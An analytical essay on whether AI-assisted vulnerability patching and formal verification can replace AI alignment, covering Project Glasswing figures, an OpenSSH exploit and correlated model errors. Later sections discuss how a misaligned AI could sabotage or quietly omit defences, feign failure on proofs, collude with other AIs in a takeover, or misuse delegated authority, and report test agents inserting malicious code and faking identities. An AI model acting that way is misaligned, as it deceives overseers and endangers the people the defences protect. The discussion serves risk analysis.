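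The secrecy is justified because publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The ledger partly makes up for it. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. But the hash can't be used to check whether an unpublished finding is real or serious. Schneier's complaint about missing patches is somewhat weaker now that there are more patches, although nobody outside Anthropic can fully explain the figures.

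### Why the fixes lag

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches, one of which was that most reports were still within the 90-day period. That reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days had run out by late August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in November belonged to those 1,596 reports, fewer than 40% of the reports would have a known fix, though Anthropic may since have dropped some as duplicates.

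Another reason was undercounting, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by having Claude look through the code. This is still a problem, and the true number could be noticeably higher. An error in the other direction matters more for hardening. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and it doesn't show how many users have installed that fix.

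The last reason was that open-source maintainers already had too much to do. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its reports so they had time to design patches. Many were also receiving large numbers of low-quality AI-generated reports from other people. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report which found that nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two poorly paid maintainers.

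Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. At that speed, a lone maintainer who handled flaws one after another could fix 26 a year. The average project on the dashboard has received between seven and eight reports, which would take that maintainer about 15 weeks. The real delay is probably longer, because the two-week average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, and in May those were mostly the ones somebody had fixed quickly.

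The reviewers are also a bottleneck. They had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the remaining findings were already known, but Anthropic says many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon, and it may push companies to act. But it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on fixes, and if they miss the deadline, the flaw becomes public while users are still exposed.

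### Companies that fix their own code

Patching seems to go much better where the people who find the flaws also own the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, organisations used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with 629 known patches in open-source projects.

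These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a "security issue" in a company's systems may be as small as a bad setting. Still, the difference is large, and it has obvious causes. A company can assign paid engineers to the work, test a fix on its own systems and install it without asking anyone. An open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer to accept it, and then on everyone who has built that code into another product to adopt it.

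Most of Glasswing's work may be of this less visible kind. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A month later, the open-source count contained fewer than 38,000 suspected flaws, so at least 91,000 of the verified ones must be outside that count. Cornelißen points out that the fixes partners make in their own software never appear in the public ledger. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part, which is probably where patching goes worst.

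The Firefox result also bears on whether developers are running out of flaws to fix. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. After the earlier search, the developers might have thought they were nearly finished. When a search finds few flaws, the code may be nearly clean, or the tool may be too weak to find the rest. The evidence for the finite-flaws argument would be stronger if a much more capable model searched the same code and found almost nothing new.

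### Nine hours from disclosure to attack

On 5 November 2026, the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, fixed a flaw that let attackers in without a valid password. The security firm Previdian saw the first attack less than nine hours after the flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an attacker gained full control of a Previdian decoy server.

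The flaw came from two decisions that were harmless separately. Some accounts should never accept a password, and the system marks them with an asterisk where the scrambled password would normally be. In 2016 OpenSSH's developers decided to scramble whatever password a visitor typed, even for these accounts, so that outsiders couldn't use the response time to work out which accounts existed. But musl, a code library in some versions of Linux, doesn't scramble passwords longer than 256 bytes and returns an asterisk to indicate failure. OpenSSH compared the two asterisks, found that they matched and let in anyone who typed a password that long.

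Özgün Kültekin found the flaw with help from what he called "agent swarms". He built OpenSSH in many combinations and tried about 17,600 unusual logins on them. In one sense this is how the finite-flaws argument is supposed to work, since AI helped a defender remove a mistake that was about ten years old. But once the flaw was disclosed, every attacker also knew where to look.

Suppose that half of the machines still unpatched install the patch each week. After nine hours, about 96% of the affected machines would still be vulnerable. If half installed it every hour instead, only about 0.2% would be. Automatic updates can bring browsers close to the hourly rate, but the owners of hospital equipment or industrial controllers often have good reasons to test an update before they install it.

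Previdian counted only eight attempts to exploit the flaw, all from one address and on one sensor. The flaw affects only certain versions of Linux and was unusually easy to exploit, so the case shouldn't be overstated. Overall, attackers seem to have used few of the flaws that AI has found. Of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited.

By that measure, defenders are well ahead, because they have patched hundreds of these flaws while attackers have used two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It may be right about human attackers, who have limited time and tend to use whatever already works. The figure is less reassuring about a misaligned AI. If AI makes it easy to turn a known flaw into a working attack, the thousands of reported but unpatched flaws matter more than the two that criminals chose. Defenders also found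 most of the 442 flaws first, so they aren't a fair sample of what attackers know.

### Proving that a whole class of flaws is absent

Nobody knows how many flaws remain after a patch. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for formal verification as a way out of the race between patching and exploitation, because a proof can rule out every flaw of a certain kind, including those nobody has found. Galois sells verification work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about proofs is logically sound.

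Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a 64-byte space, are the most promising target. They are the largest class of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in programs written in C and C++, two older languages that much of the world's basic software still uses. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that they make up around 70% of serious issues at organisations such as Microsoft. Memory safety is also simple to specify, and it is much the same for every program.

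In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published the proofs for 123 open-source libraries discussed earlier. They started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which checks open-source software by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the program didn't crash on the inputs it received. Claude turned such tests into specifications covering all inputs up to a certain size, then wrote proofs that the programs met them.

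EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs across 123 libraries exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code to catch impossible situations). The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A test program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The small core of Rocq, the proof system formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

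A program with bugs can't be proved correct, so trying to prove it correct is also a very strict search for bugs. Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. That error now has a CVE.

#### What the 123 proofs leave out

The proofs apply to specially built test programs that pass input to a library and wait for the result, so they don't cover any library functions the tests never call. The model also assumes that only one thread runs at a time, but real programs often run several, which can interfere with each other and cause failures. It doesn't cover hardware faults or dynamic linking, in which a program loads some of its code only when it runs. Claude couldn't find proofs for some of the libraries' tests.

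The proofs are also about code for RISC-V, a family of processors much less common than the x86 chips in most laptops and servers. Verification for x86 is at an earlier stage. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that its makers believe is the first published one to cover the complete behaviour of a Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor. Leip says that x86 is notably harder to model. Working on the finished machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's text into instructions, but it also prevents a proof for one kind of chip from carrying over to another.

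No one's phone or web server began running proven software in October. The bug fixes reach users sooner, and they apply to the library on any processor. The maintainers who handle Glasswing's reports also have to handle these fixes, and the proof for a corrected library covers only people who install it.

Memory safety is also only part of security. The OpenSSH flaw involved no memory error or crash; the program ran as written and let the wrong person log in. A proof ruling it out would have needed a specification such as "nobody logs in to an account without a valid credential", covering OpenSSH and musl together. Glasswing has found other flaws of this kind. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that show a website is genuine. In the messaging platform Rocket.Chat, Claude found a way to skip the login and act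 as an administrator.

The liblzma project shows the same limit. AI agents wrote 22 proofs covering the main parts of this compression library's decoder, and humans approved every change to the specifications. In 2024, a trusted contributor planted a back door in liblzma by hiding it in the system used to build and release the software, so even a perfect proof of memory safety would not have prevented the attack.

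### How well AI writes verified code

Proofs about existing libraries reduce the stock of old flaws (*N* in the earlier formula). Verified new code would have a larger effect in the long run because it would reduce *b*, the number of flaws that developers add each year. To produce such code, an AI has to write both a program and its proof from a specification.

Language models have quickly become better at writing provably correct code, though results from different tests aren't directly comparable. In 2025 Tegmark and several colleagues gave off-the-shelf models thousands of specifications and asked for code that provably met them. The success rates, which are now out of date, were 82% in Dafny, a language designed to make verification easy; 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust; and 27% in Lean, a system that mathematicians also use.

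*RAIN* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes proofs about software in Rocq. It succeeded on over 90% of the proofs from a software project released after the language model, so it can't have memorised them. It also cost much less than general coding agents. In a test that ScienceToStartup summarises, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, but the benchmark's stricter automatic scoring accepted only 81.3%. The gap matters because a proof checker can't detect a wrong specification. If a fifth of specifications need a human to check them, human attention again limits the pace.

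Benchmark problems are also small and self-contained. A more realistic case is Rust's standard library, the collection of basic functions that almost every Rust program uses. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, contributors wrote 725 verification tests by hand in the first year, along with more than 50 proofs for harder code, before reaching the limit of what they could do manually.

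Anthropic and Theorem also tried a larger piece of new code. Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python should behave. To check the description itself, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 differences. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. This is a sensible way to check a specification, but it requires a trusted older program to compare against, which wouldn't exist for something new.

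Even good verified code has to replace the software people use now. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore suggests that funders looking for lower-risk projects should choose widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and have concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions.

### How much critical software either method has reached

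None of these figures gives the share of the world's critical software that is now safe. Anthropic's dashboard counts findings and projects, and the work with Theorem counts libraries. To calculate the share, someone would need a list of the software that critical systems depend on, including the private code in power stations, banks and hospitals, and would need to know which version each system runs.

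The best available figure on patching is that 12% of reported open-source flaws have a known fix. The share of programs with every known flaw fixed could be very different, since a program with ten known vulnerabilities is still open to attack after its maintainers fix nine. The partners in Glasswing have probably done much better with their own products, but they haven't published enough for outsiders to tell how much better. Industrial equipment is further behind, and Anthropic's programme to bring Claude to the people who defend it only began in October.

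The share of critical software running today with a machine-checked proof of even memory safety is probably very small, and the share with a proof that it can't give the wrong person access must be smaller still. HACMS and seL4 had shown before the 2026 proofs that verified software can work in real machines, but it remained rare. The 2026 proofs cover 123 libraries under conditions that few deployed systems match.

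## Whether the AI that builds the defences can be trusted

Formal verification by hand took too much labour to spread widely, but Claude wrote its proofs about 123 libraries in a few weeks. Hardening most of the world's critical software within a few years would therefore require AI to do most of the work. But a misaligned AI that might want to attack later has a reason to do that work badly. This is probably the most serious objection to the claim that hardening can replace alignment, because people would need some assurance about the AI's goals before they could rely on the defences it built.

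An AI that seeks power may do safety work worse than other work, such as making AI more capable. Carlsmith, who wants AI to help harden the world, calls this danger "differential sabotage". Such sabotage is easiest where people can't judge the quality of the work.

### Neglecting the defences that matter

In July 2025, Buterin's critics applied the objection to the race ending of AI 2027, in which the leading AIs are all misaligned and work together. Demski pointed out that those same AIs would develop Buterin's defensive technologies. If one technology would hinder a takeover, the AIs could fail to develop it or develop a poor version.

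Davidson wondered whether an AI building defences could hold back ideas without giving itself away. People might think of something the AI should have thought of, realise that it was holding back, and train it to stop. The training might even remove the misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought a misaligned AI could easily get away with running plenty of showy defensive projects and leaving out only the ones that would stop it. He compared this to OpenAI. If its leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would be developing better forms of corporate governance and lobbying to make them compulsory for every AI company. In his view they aren't doing this, but hardly anyone treats that as proof of bad intent, because there is no strong consensus that they should.

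Davidson then suggested a test in which the company's staff ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and human experts separately write their own list of 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the staff can train the AI not to leave such ideas out. Davidson admitted that the company in the scenario probably wouldn't make the effort, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

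Kokotajlo applied the same test to OpenAI. He thought that if outside experts listed the ten best ways to prevent a concentration of power, OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Nobody was making a fuss about this, and he doubted that a fuss would work.

For example, suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance that their AI is misaligned, and its list lacks a project that the experts favour. A misaligned AI would leave the project out 90% of the time. If the project is controversial, an aligned AI might leave it out 30% of the time, so the omission raises the chance of misalignment only to 43%. People who disagreed before will probably still disagree. If nearly every expert considers the project essential, an aligned AI might leave it out only 5% of the time, so the omission raises the chance to 82%.

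A misaligned AI could also work this out and list everything the experts consider essential. But it would then have to help with those projects, which is much of what Davidson wanted. The test can't detect when the AI leaves out a defence that only it is clever enough to think of.

Finnveden disputed the analogy. He argued that a few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a lot. A whole company demanding defensive work from its own AI is more like the second case. Kokotajlo conceded this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and were more worried about competitors, with only a few junior employees suspicious of it. Those employees couldn't tell an AI with slightly different priorities from a malign one well enough to convince their colleagues.

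Finnveden's reply suggests a way around the problem of consensus. A company doesn't have to agree on why a project is missing before it orders the AI to do it. It could make a rule in advance that human experts choose the priorities, so that nobody has to accuse the AI of anything. The AI could still do the work badly. People can measure how much virus an air filter removes, but it is much harder to measure whether a program meant to detect manipulation would notice manipulation by a superintelligence.

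There is little sign of such sabotage so far. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case, though some of the models often refused the work. Refusals are at least visible, so staff can reassign the task. The result is weaker evidence about neglect, because coding assistants mostly work on tasks that people have chosen for them. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

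### What a checked proof changes

Formal proofs remove a large part of the problem, because nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a sound checker accepts.

But the checker can't verify an AI's report that it couldn't find a proof. Claude failed to find proofs for some of the tests in the project with Theorem, and there is no reason to think it held back. A misaligned AI, however, could deliberately fail on the programs it wanted to keep open to attack, and its report would look the same. Defenders can have a different AI or people attempt the failed proofs, and they can isolate any program that remains unproved.

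Somebody also has to decide what to secure. If a water company runs 40 programs and its AI verifies 39 of them, the remaining one may be the maintenance tool that can change all the others. The choice of specification matters just as much. An AI could correctly prove that a login program never writes outside its own memory but not mention that the program lets in people without a valid password, so a flaw like the one in OpenSSH would remain.

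Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that proofs help at all against a superintelligence. Ruthenis argued that any tool the AI offered people for checking its honesty would be "poisoned", even a mathematically verifiable one. The AI would exploit bugs in the proof checker or predictable mistakes in how people understand the tool. Using several independent checkers makes bugs harder to exploit. Human misunderstanding is more worrying, but the risk depends on the specification. "This program exits normally on any input under 64 MB" leaves little room for misunderstanding, but a description of everything a national power grid may and may not do could run to thousands of lines and might contain a harmful exception that no reader notices.

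In the thesis for ARIA's new Safeguarded AI plans, Ammann expects the need for trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI writes more of the proofs. The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit them by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. People would also need reason to believe that a proof applies to the version of the system they actually use.

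ARIA assumes that AI can help a great deal without blind trust, but acknowledges that how much people gain "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". It is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods continue to work as AI becomes more capable, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

An AI that nobody trusts can still produce useful proofs, but people have to choose its tasks, write or audit every specification, and investigate its failures. The less they trust it, the more of this work they have to do themselves, which slows hardening. Most other kinds of hardening can't be checked by proof. A vaccine needs trials, and a plan for defending a city against drones needs exercises and judgement, so a misaligned adviser has far more room to mislead people.

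### Why the two layers can fail together

People who treat hardening as a second layer often multiply the chance that alignment fails by the chance that the defences fail to estimate the risk that both fail. This is correct only if the second number is the chance that the defences fail when the AI is misaligned.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading AIs are misaligned and attempt a takeover, and that well-built defences stop 90% of attempts. The risk of a successful takeover is then 20% × 10%, or 2%. But suppose the same AIs build the defences, and misaligned ones would sabotage them so that they stop only half of attempts. The risk is then 20% × 50%, or 10%, which is five times the estimate that treats the quality of the defences as independent of whether the AIs are aligned.

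| If the AIs are misaligned | Attempts stopped | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| There are no defences | 0% | 20% |
| They can't affect the defences | 90% | 2% |
| They have a one-in-four chance of spoiling the defences | 80% on average | 4% |
| They certainly spoil the defences | 50% | 10% |

Even spoiled defences halve the risk in this calculation, so it is no argument against building them. It does mean that alignment work helps in two ways, by making an attack less likely and by making the defences more likely to be as good as they seem.

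Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. If the AI that built the defences also runs the simulated attacks, it can avoid testing the holes it left, and everyone will go on believing the 90% figure. Better technology doesn't necessarily help either. Defences that could stop 99% of attempts would still leave the risk at 10% if a misaligned builder could weaken them so that they stopped only half.

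It would help more to add a layer that people build without AI, so that the AI can't spoil it. Even if this layer stopped only 40% of the attacks that get through the others, it would cut the risk in the table's worst case from 10% to 6%. Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compared seven methods with seven possible reasons for failure and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of them. They recommend prioritising methods that fail for different reasons, even over some more reliable ones.

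Safety engineers have long dealt with the same difficulty. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a common cause defeats two barriers from the chance that each fails by itself:

*P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂*

Here q_cc is the chance of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances of independent failure when the common cause is absent. If q₁ and q₂ are each 1% and q_cc is 0.1%, the chance that both barriers fail is about 0.11%, and the common cause accounts for over 90% of it. Engineers therefore make barriers work in different ways. For example, they may detect a cooling failure through flow, pressure or temperature, and have a separate safety system cut the power.

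The counterpart of that separate system in hardening might be a mechanical relief valve that no computer controls, or a verified kernel that people finished before powerful AI existed. These are scarce and expensive compared with what AI can produce, but an AI's goals can't have affected their design.

### Whether the defender must be as dangerous as the attacker

Even an honest builder poses a problem if it needs the same abilities as an attacker. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that, to protect people indefinitely from misaligned AI, a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AIs it defends against, though its level of skill may differ and it may need other abilities too. Security services that fight terrorists must be able to shoot, and people who protect computers must understand how hackers break in. Attackers and defenders need the same knowledge of the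 systems involved, and both must search for weaknesses.

If this is right, a weak and obviously harmless AI can't defend humanity against a strong one. People would have to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and then rely on its not wanting to.

Project Glasswing supports part of the thesis. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was the most capable model the company had trained. Anthropic gave a version with relevant safeguards removed to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. The defenders wanted the model for its skill at finding flaws, which would also make it dangerous if attackers had it.

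The same post gives a good reason to doubt its own thesis. An attacker only has to find one vulnerability, so a defender has to make sure there are none. Formal verification can rule out a whole category of attacks at once, without the defender finding every flaw, and it takes different skills from hacking. The skills may overlap more than this suggests, since Claude found hundreds of bugs while trying to write proofs. But a program that has been correct since its release doesn't need an AI to guard it, whatever skills were needed to write it.

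The thesis seems strongest for active defence, where a guardian has to notice an attack and respond. Dynomight, in *The second system problem*, asks what happens if one person builds a perfectly safe AI and a careless neighbour builds another that isn't safe. The obvious answer is to have the first AI stop the second, but many ways of making an AI safe would also make it lose:

- An AI with limited abilities would be outwitted by an unlimited one.
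- An AI that only answers questions couldn't intervene.
- An AI in a sealed environment couldn't stop a thief from stealing nuclear launch codes.

The guardian AI's owners give it control of weapons, let it watch the whole biosphere and allow it to release its own viruses to fight a plague. Even with these powers, it may lose to an AI that lacks its safety measures if any of those measures make it slower or less capable. Its owners then have to hope that nobody ever catches up, that safety measures don't reduce performance, or that the guardian will use whatever means necessary to stop everyone else from building AI.

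Dynomight considers hardening as an alternative to alignment, and compares it to defending a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If people spread out evenly at the average density of the continental United States, only about 1,200 would be within the heavy-damage radius of even the largest American warhead, but there would be no more cities. An intelligent attacker could also switch to another form of attack, such as destroying the ozone layer.

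Legal limits also make a defending AI's job harder. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an attacking AI can spread across hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, while a defending AI has to obey the law. An AI police force could act only after a crime and only in its own country, so an AI that took power through legal manipulation might never give it grounds to act. Defenders do have lawful money, staff and help from the authorities. Governments could also give them wider powers, but the more powerful a defender is, the more its own alignment matters. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists people's distrust of good AGIs as one reason those AGIs might fail to protect them. That distrust would be sensible as long as nobody could verify an AGI's goals.

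Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, which would avoid much of this problem. Kokotajlo shares the preference but thinks people don't always have the choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He concludes that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though it may be acceptable if weaker ones aren't. Protections such as clean air and verified code don't require anyone to give weapons to an AI, so hardening should rely on them wherever they work.

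### Whether many aligned AIs can contain a few misaligned ones

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is more hopeful. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that the harm a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence would doom humanity if it were the only superintelligence, but people could survive it in a world with many aligned ones.

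Barak divides the world's computing power into what attackers use, what defenders use, and what goes to ordinary business. People mostly want aligned AIs for work other than defence, so only part of those AIs' computing power goes to defence. If misaligned AIs control 1% of the total and aligned AIs use a fifth of the other 99% for defence, the defenders have about 20 times the attackers' computing power. That is enough if stopping an attack takes ten times as much computing power as making one, but not if it takes thirty times as much. If the misaligned share grows to 5%, the defenders' advantage falls to less than four to one. Barak therefore wants a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times.

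Barak also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, and aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give them time to prepare. A commenter replied that superintelligence might compress a century of progress into five years. Aligned AIs would then need to build a working defence against every lethal invention of that century, each very quickly. A defence can be possible in principle but still out of reach, as a defence against an asteroid would have been in 1825. Barak answered that he wasn't promising safety. He was describing a world in which the misaligned AIs are completely outmatched, as North Korea is by the United States, rather than one in which the two sides are nearly equal, as the United States and Russia are in nuclear weapons.

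The argument depends on the misaligned AIs being a minority. Suppose a hundred companies each have a 5% chance of building a misaligned AI. If those chances are independent, there is practically no chance that more than half of the AIs are misaligned. But if all the companies use the same training method, and there is a 5% chance that it gives every AI the same hidden flaw, there is a 5% chance that every AI is misaligned. Another of Barak's commenters thought something like the second case was likely, since AIs are much more alike than people are and would go wrong for the same reasons.

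#### How independent today's models are

Research on forecasting gives some idea of how alike current models are. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of one model got the same questions wrong. The average correlation was about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent forecasters that *N* copies are worth is

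*N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),*

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

Buying from several companies gives limited protection because their models tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they have different developers and designs. If that pattern continues, AIs' errors will become more correlated as the AIs improve.

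These results may exaggerate the problem. Sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when an event is surprising, so some of the correlation comes from the questions rather than the models. Shared mistakes about an election also don't show that models share a wish to take over. Still, the findings fit Demski's worry about AIs that companies train in similar ways, and they suggest that a thousand copies of one model would provide less protection than a thousand independent guards.

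#### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

Misaligned AIs might work together even if they had different goals. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could have the advantage if they outnumbered people and coordinated against them.

Davidson hoped that one of the AIs would inform on the others, partly because conspirators can't trust each other much. Davidson pointed out that revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't need to rely on promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

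Finnveden doubts whether people could judge an informer's accusations, because they might be unable to find out the important facts, and the arguments might be too tangled for them to find the error. Davidson suggested that some evidence would remain easy to understand. The conspirators would then have to stick to plans too complicated for an informer to explain, which would rule out simpler and perhaps better ones. So an informer could help somewhat even if people can't follow most of what it tells them.

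If at least one company's AI is aligned, hardening could help considerably. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning its AI to set a careful company back by more than that. Davidson replied that a six-month lag should be tolerable if it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Defences that slow an attacker would then give a slightly weaker aligned AI time to respond. Davidson sees this as a reason not to merge all the AI companies into one project, since a single project has to get alignment right the first time.

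### An AI that doesn't need to break in

Most of the defences in the previous sections keep intruders out, but they protect much less against an AI that people have let in. A verified payment system can guarantee that no money moves without authorisation, but if the bank has authorised an AI to make payments, any payment the AI decides to make counts as authorised.

Security specialists call this the insider problem, and they have partial remedies. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve payments of up to £10,000 each, and it handles 5,000 a day. It could send £50m to the wrong people in one day without exceeding its authority. A daily limit of £1m would cut the possible loss by 98%, and a proof could show that nobody can get around the limit. But if customers need to make £30m of genuine payments a day, staff would have to approve the other £29m. Tighter limits make an AI safer but less useful,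 and a competitor may do without them.

A government can delegate even more authority to an AI. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists eight ways in which a misaligned Claude model might contribute to a catastrophe, including "decision sabotage within major governments". In that case, officials would have installed the AI and asked for its advice, so it would have gained its influence without hacking anything. Requiring two people to approve an important decision offers less protection if both rely on the same AI to describe the situation.

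An AI without authority may also try to get it by persuasion. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents in a British government test tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. The test conditions were deliberately permissive.

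Proofs could make this sort of persuasion less effective. If a project accepts only changes that come with a proof of a fixed security property, a tired maintainer can't approve code that violates it. An attacker would have to persuade people to weaken the property, and people are more likely to notice and discuss that. But this works only where someone can write the property down. No one has a formal specification for a wise budget or a justified war, so proofs wouldn't protect important decisions like these from a persuasive AI adviser.

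### Handing over authority without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many small, voluntary decisions, even if no AI sought power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers, who are also the consumers. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Governments that tax the profits of AI would depend less on their citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Even dictators have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and an automated army would remove that limit on a government's power.

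Competition would push companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every investment may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. People could try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that gain most from AI would have more and more money to spend on influencing politics. As people lost economic power, they would find it harder to keep political power.

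A ministry might ask an AI to draft regulations. If the drafts are good, after a few years the ministry might also let the AI choose between them, with the minister only signing. Eventually nobody in the ministry would be able to write a regulation or explain why the AI prefers one to another. A defence that looks for attacks would not detect this, because no one would have stolen a password or broken a rule, and each step would probably have improved the regulations.

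This serious gap in hardening is also a gap in alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because a company's perfectly obedient AI would still help that company replace its workers. They know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Ammann, one of the co-authors, asks in a programme thesis for ARIA how institutions can absorb the new technology without people losing the means to keep those institutions working in human interests.

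Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios underestimate people. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, and they show a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, possibly long before AI was advanced enough to replace them. The process might then stall, reverse or take a different course in different countries.

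Jedlička's objection has some historical support, but much past resistance worked because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and protests to become less effective as that need disappears and AI makes unrest easier to predict and suppress. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed while companies and governments still need people.

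## How much time hardening needs and how much there is

Even a trustworthy defence is useful only if people finish it before an AI can defeat the defences already in place. AI shortens both the time needed to secure the systems that matter and the time left to do it.

### From a finished design to a protected country

Engineers have to design a defence and prove or test that it works. Factories then make any hardware it needs, technicians install it, and owners retire old equipment that can't use the defence. AI has already made the first two steps much faster for software, as Claude's proofs about 123 libraries show. Past changes to equipment suggest that the later steps are much slower.

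| Change | What people had to do | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors on American airliners | Design, certify, make and fit doors for several thousand aircraft | About 19 months, from September 2001 to April 2003 |
| Moving home and office computers from Windows 10 to Windows 11 | Download an update or, for many older machines, buy a new computer | Four years after the release, about 40% of Windows computers still ran Windows 10 |
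| Smart meters in Britain | Visit each home | The programme began in 2011 and had reached about two-thirds of meters by the end of 2024 |
| Industrial control equipment | Replace it, usually at the end of its life | A typical life is 10 to 15 years |

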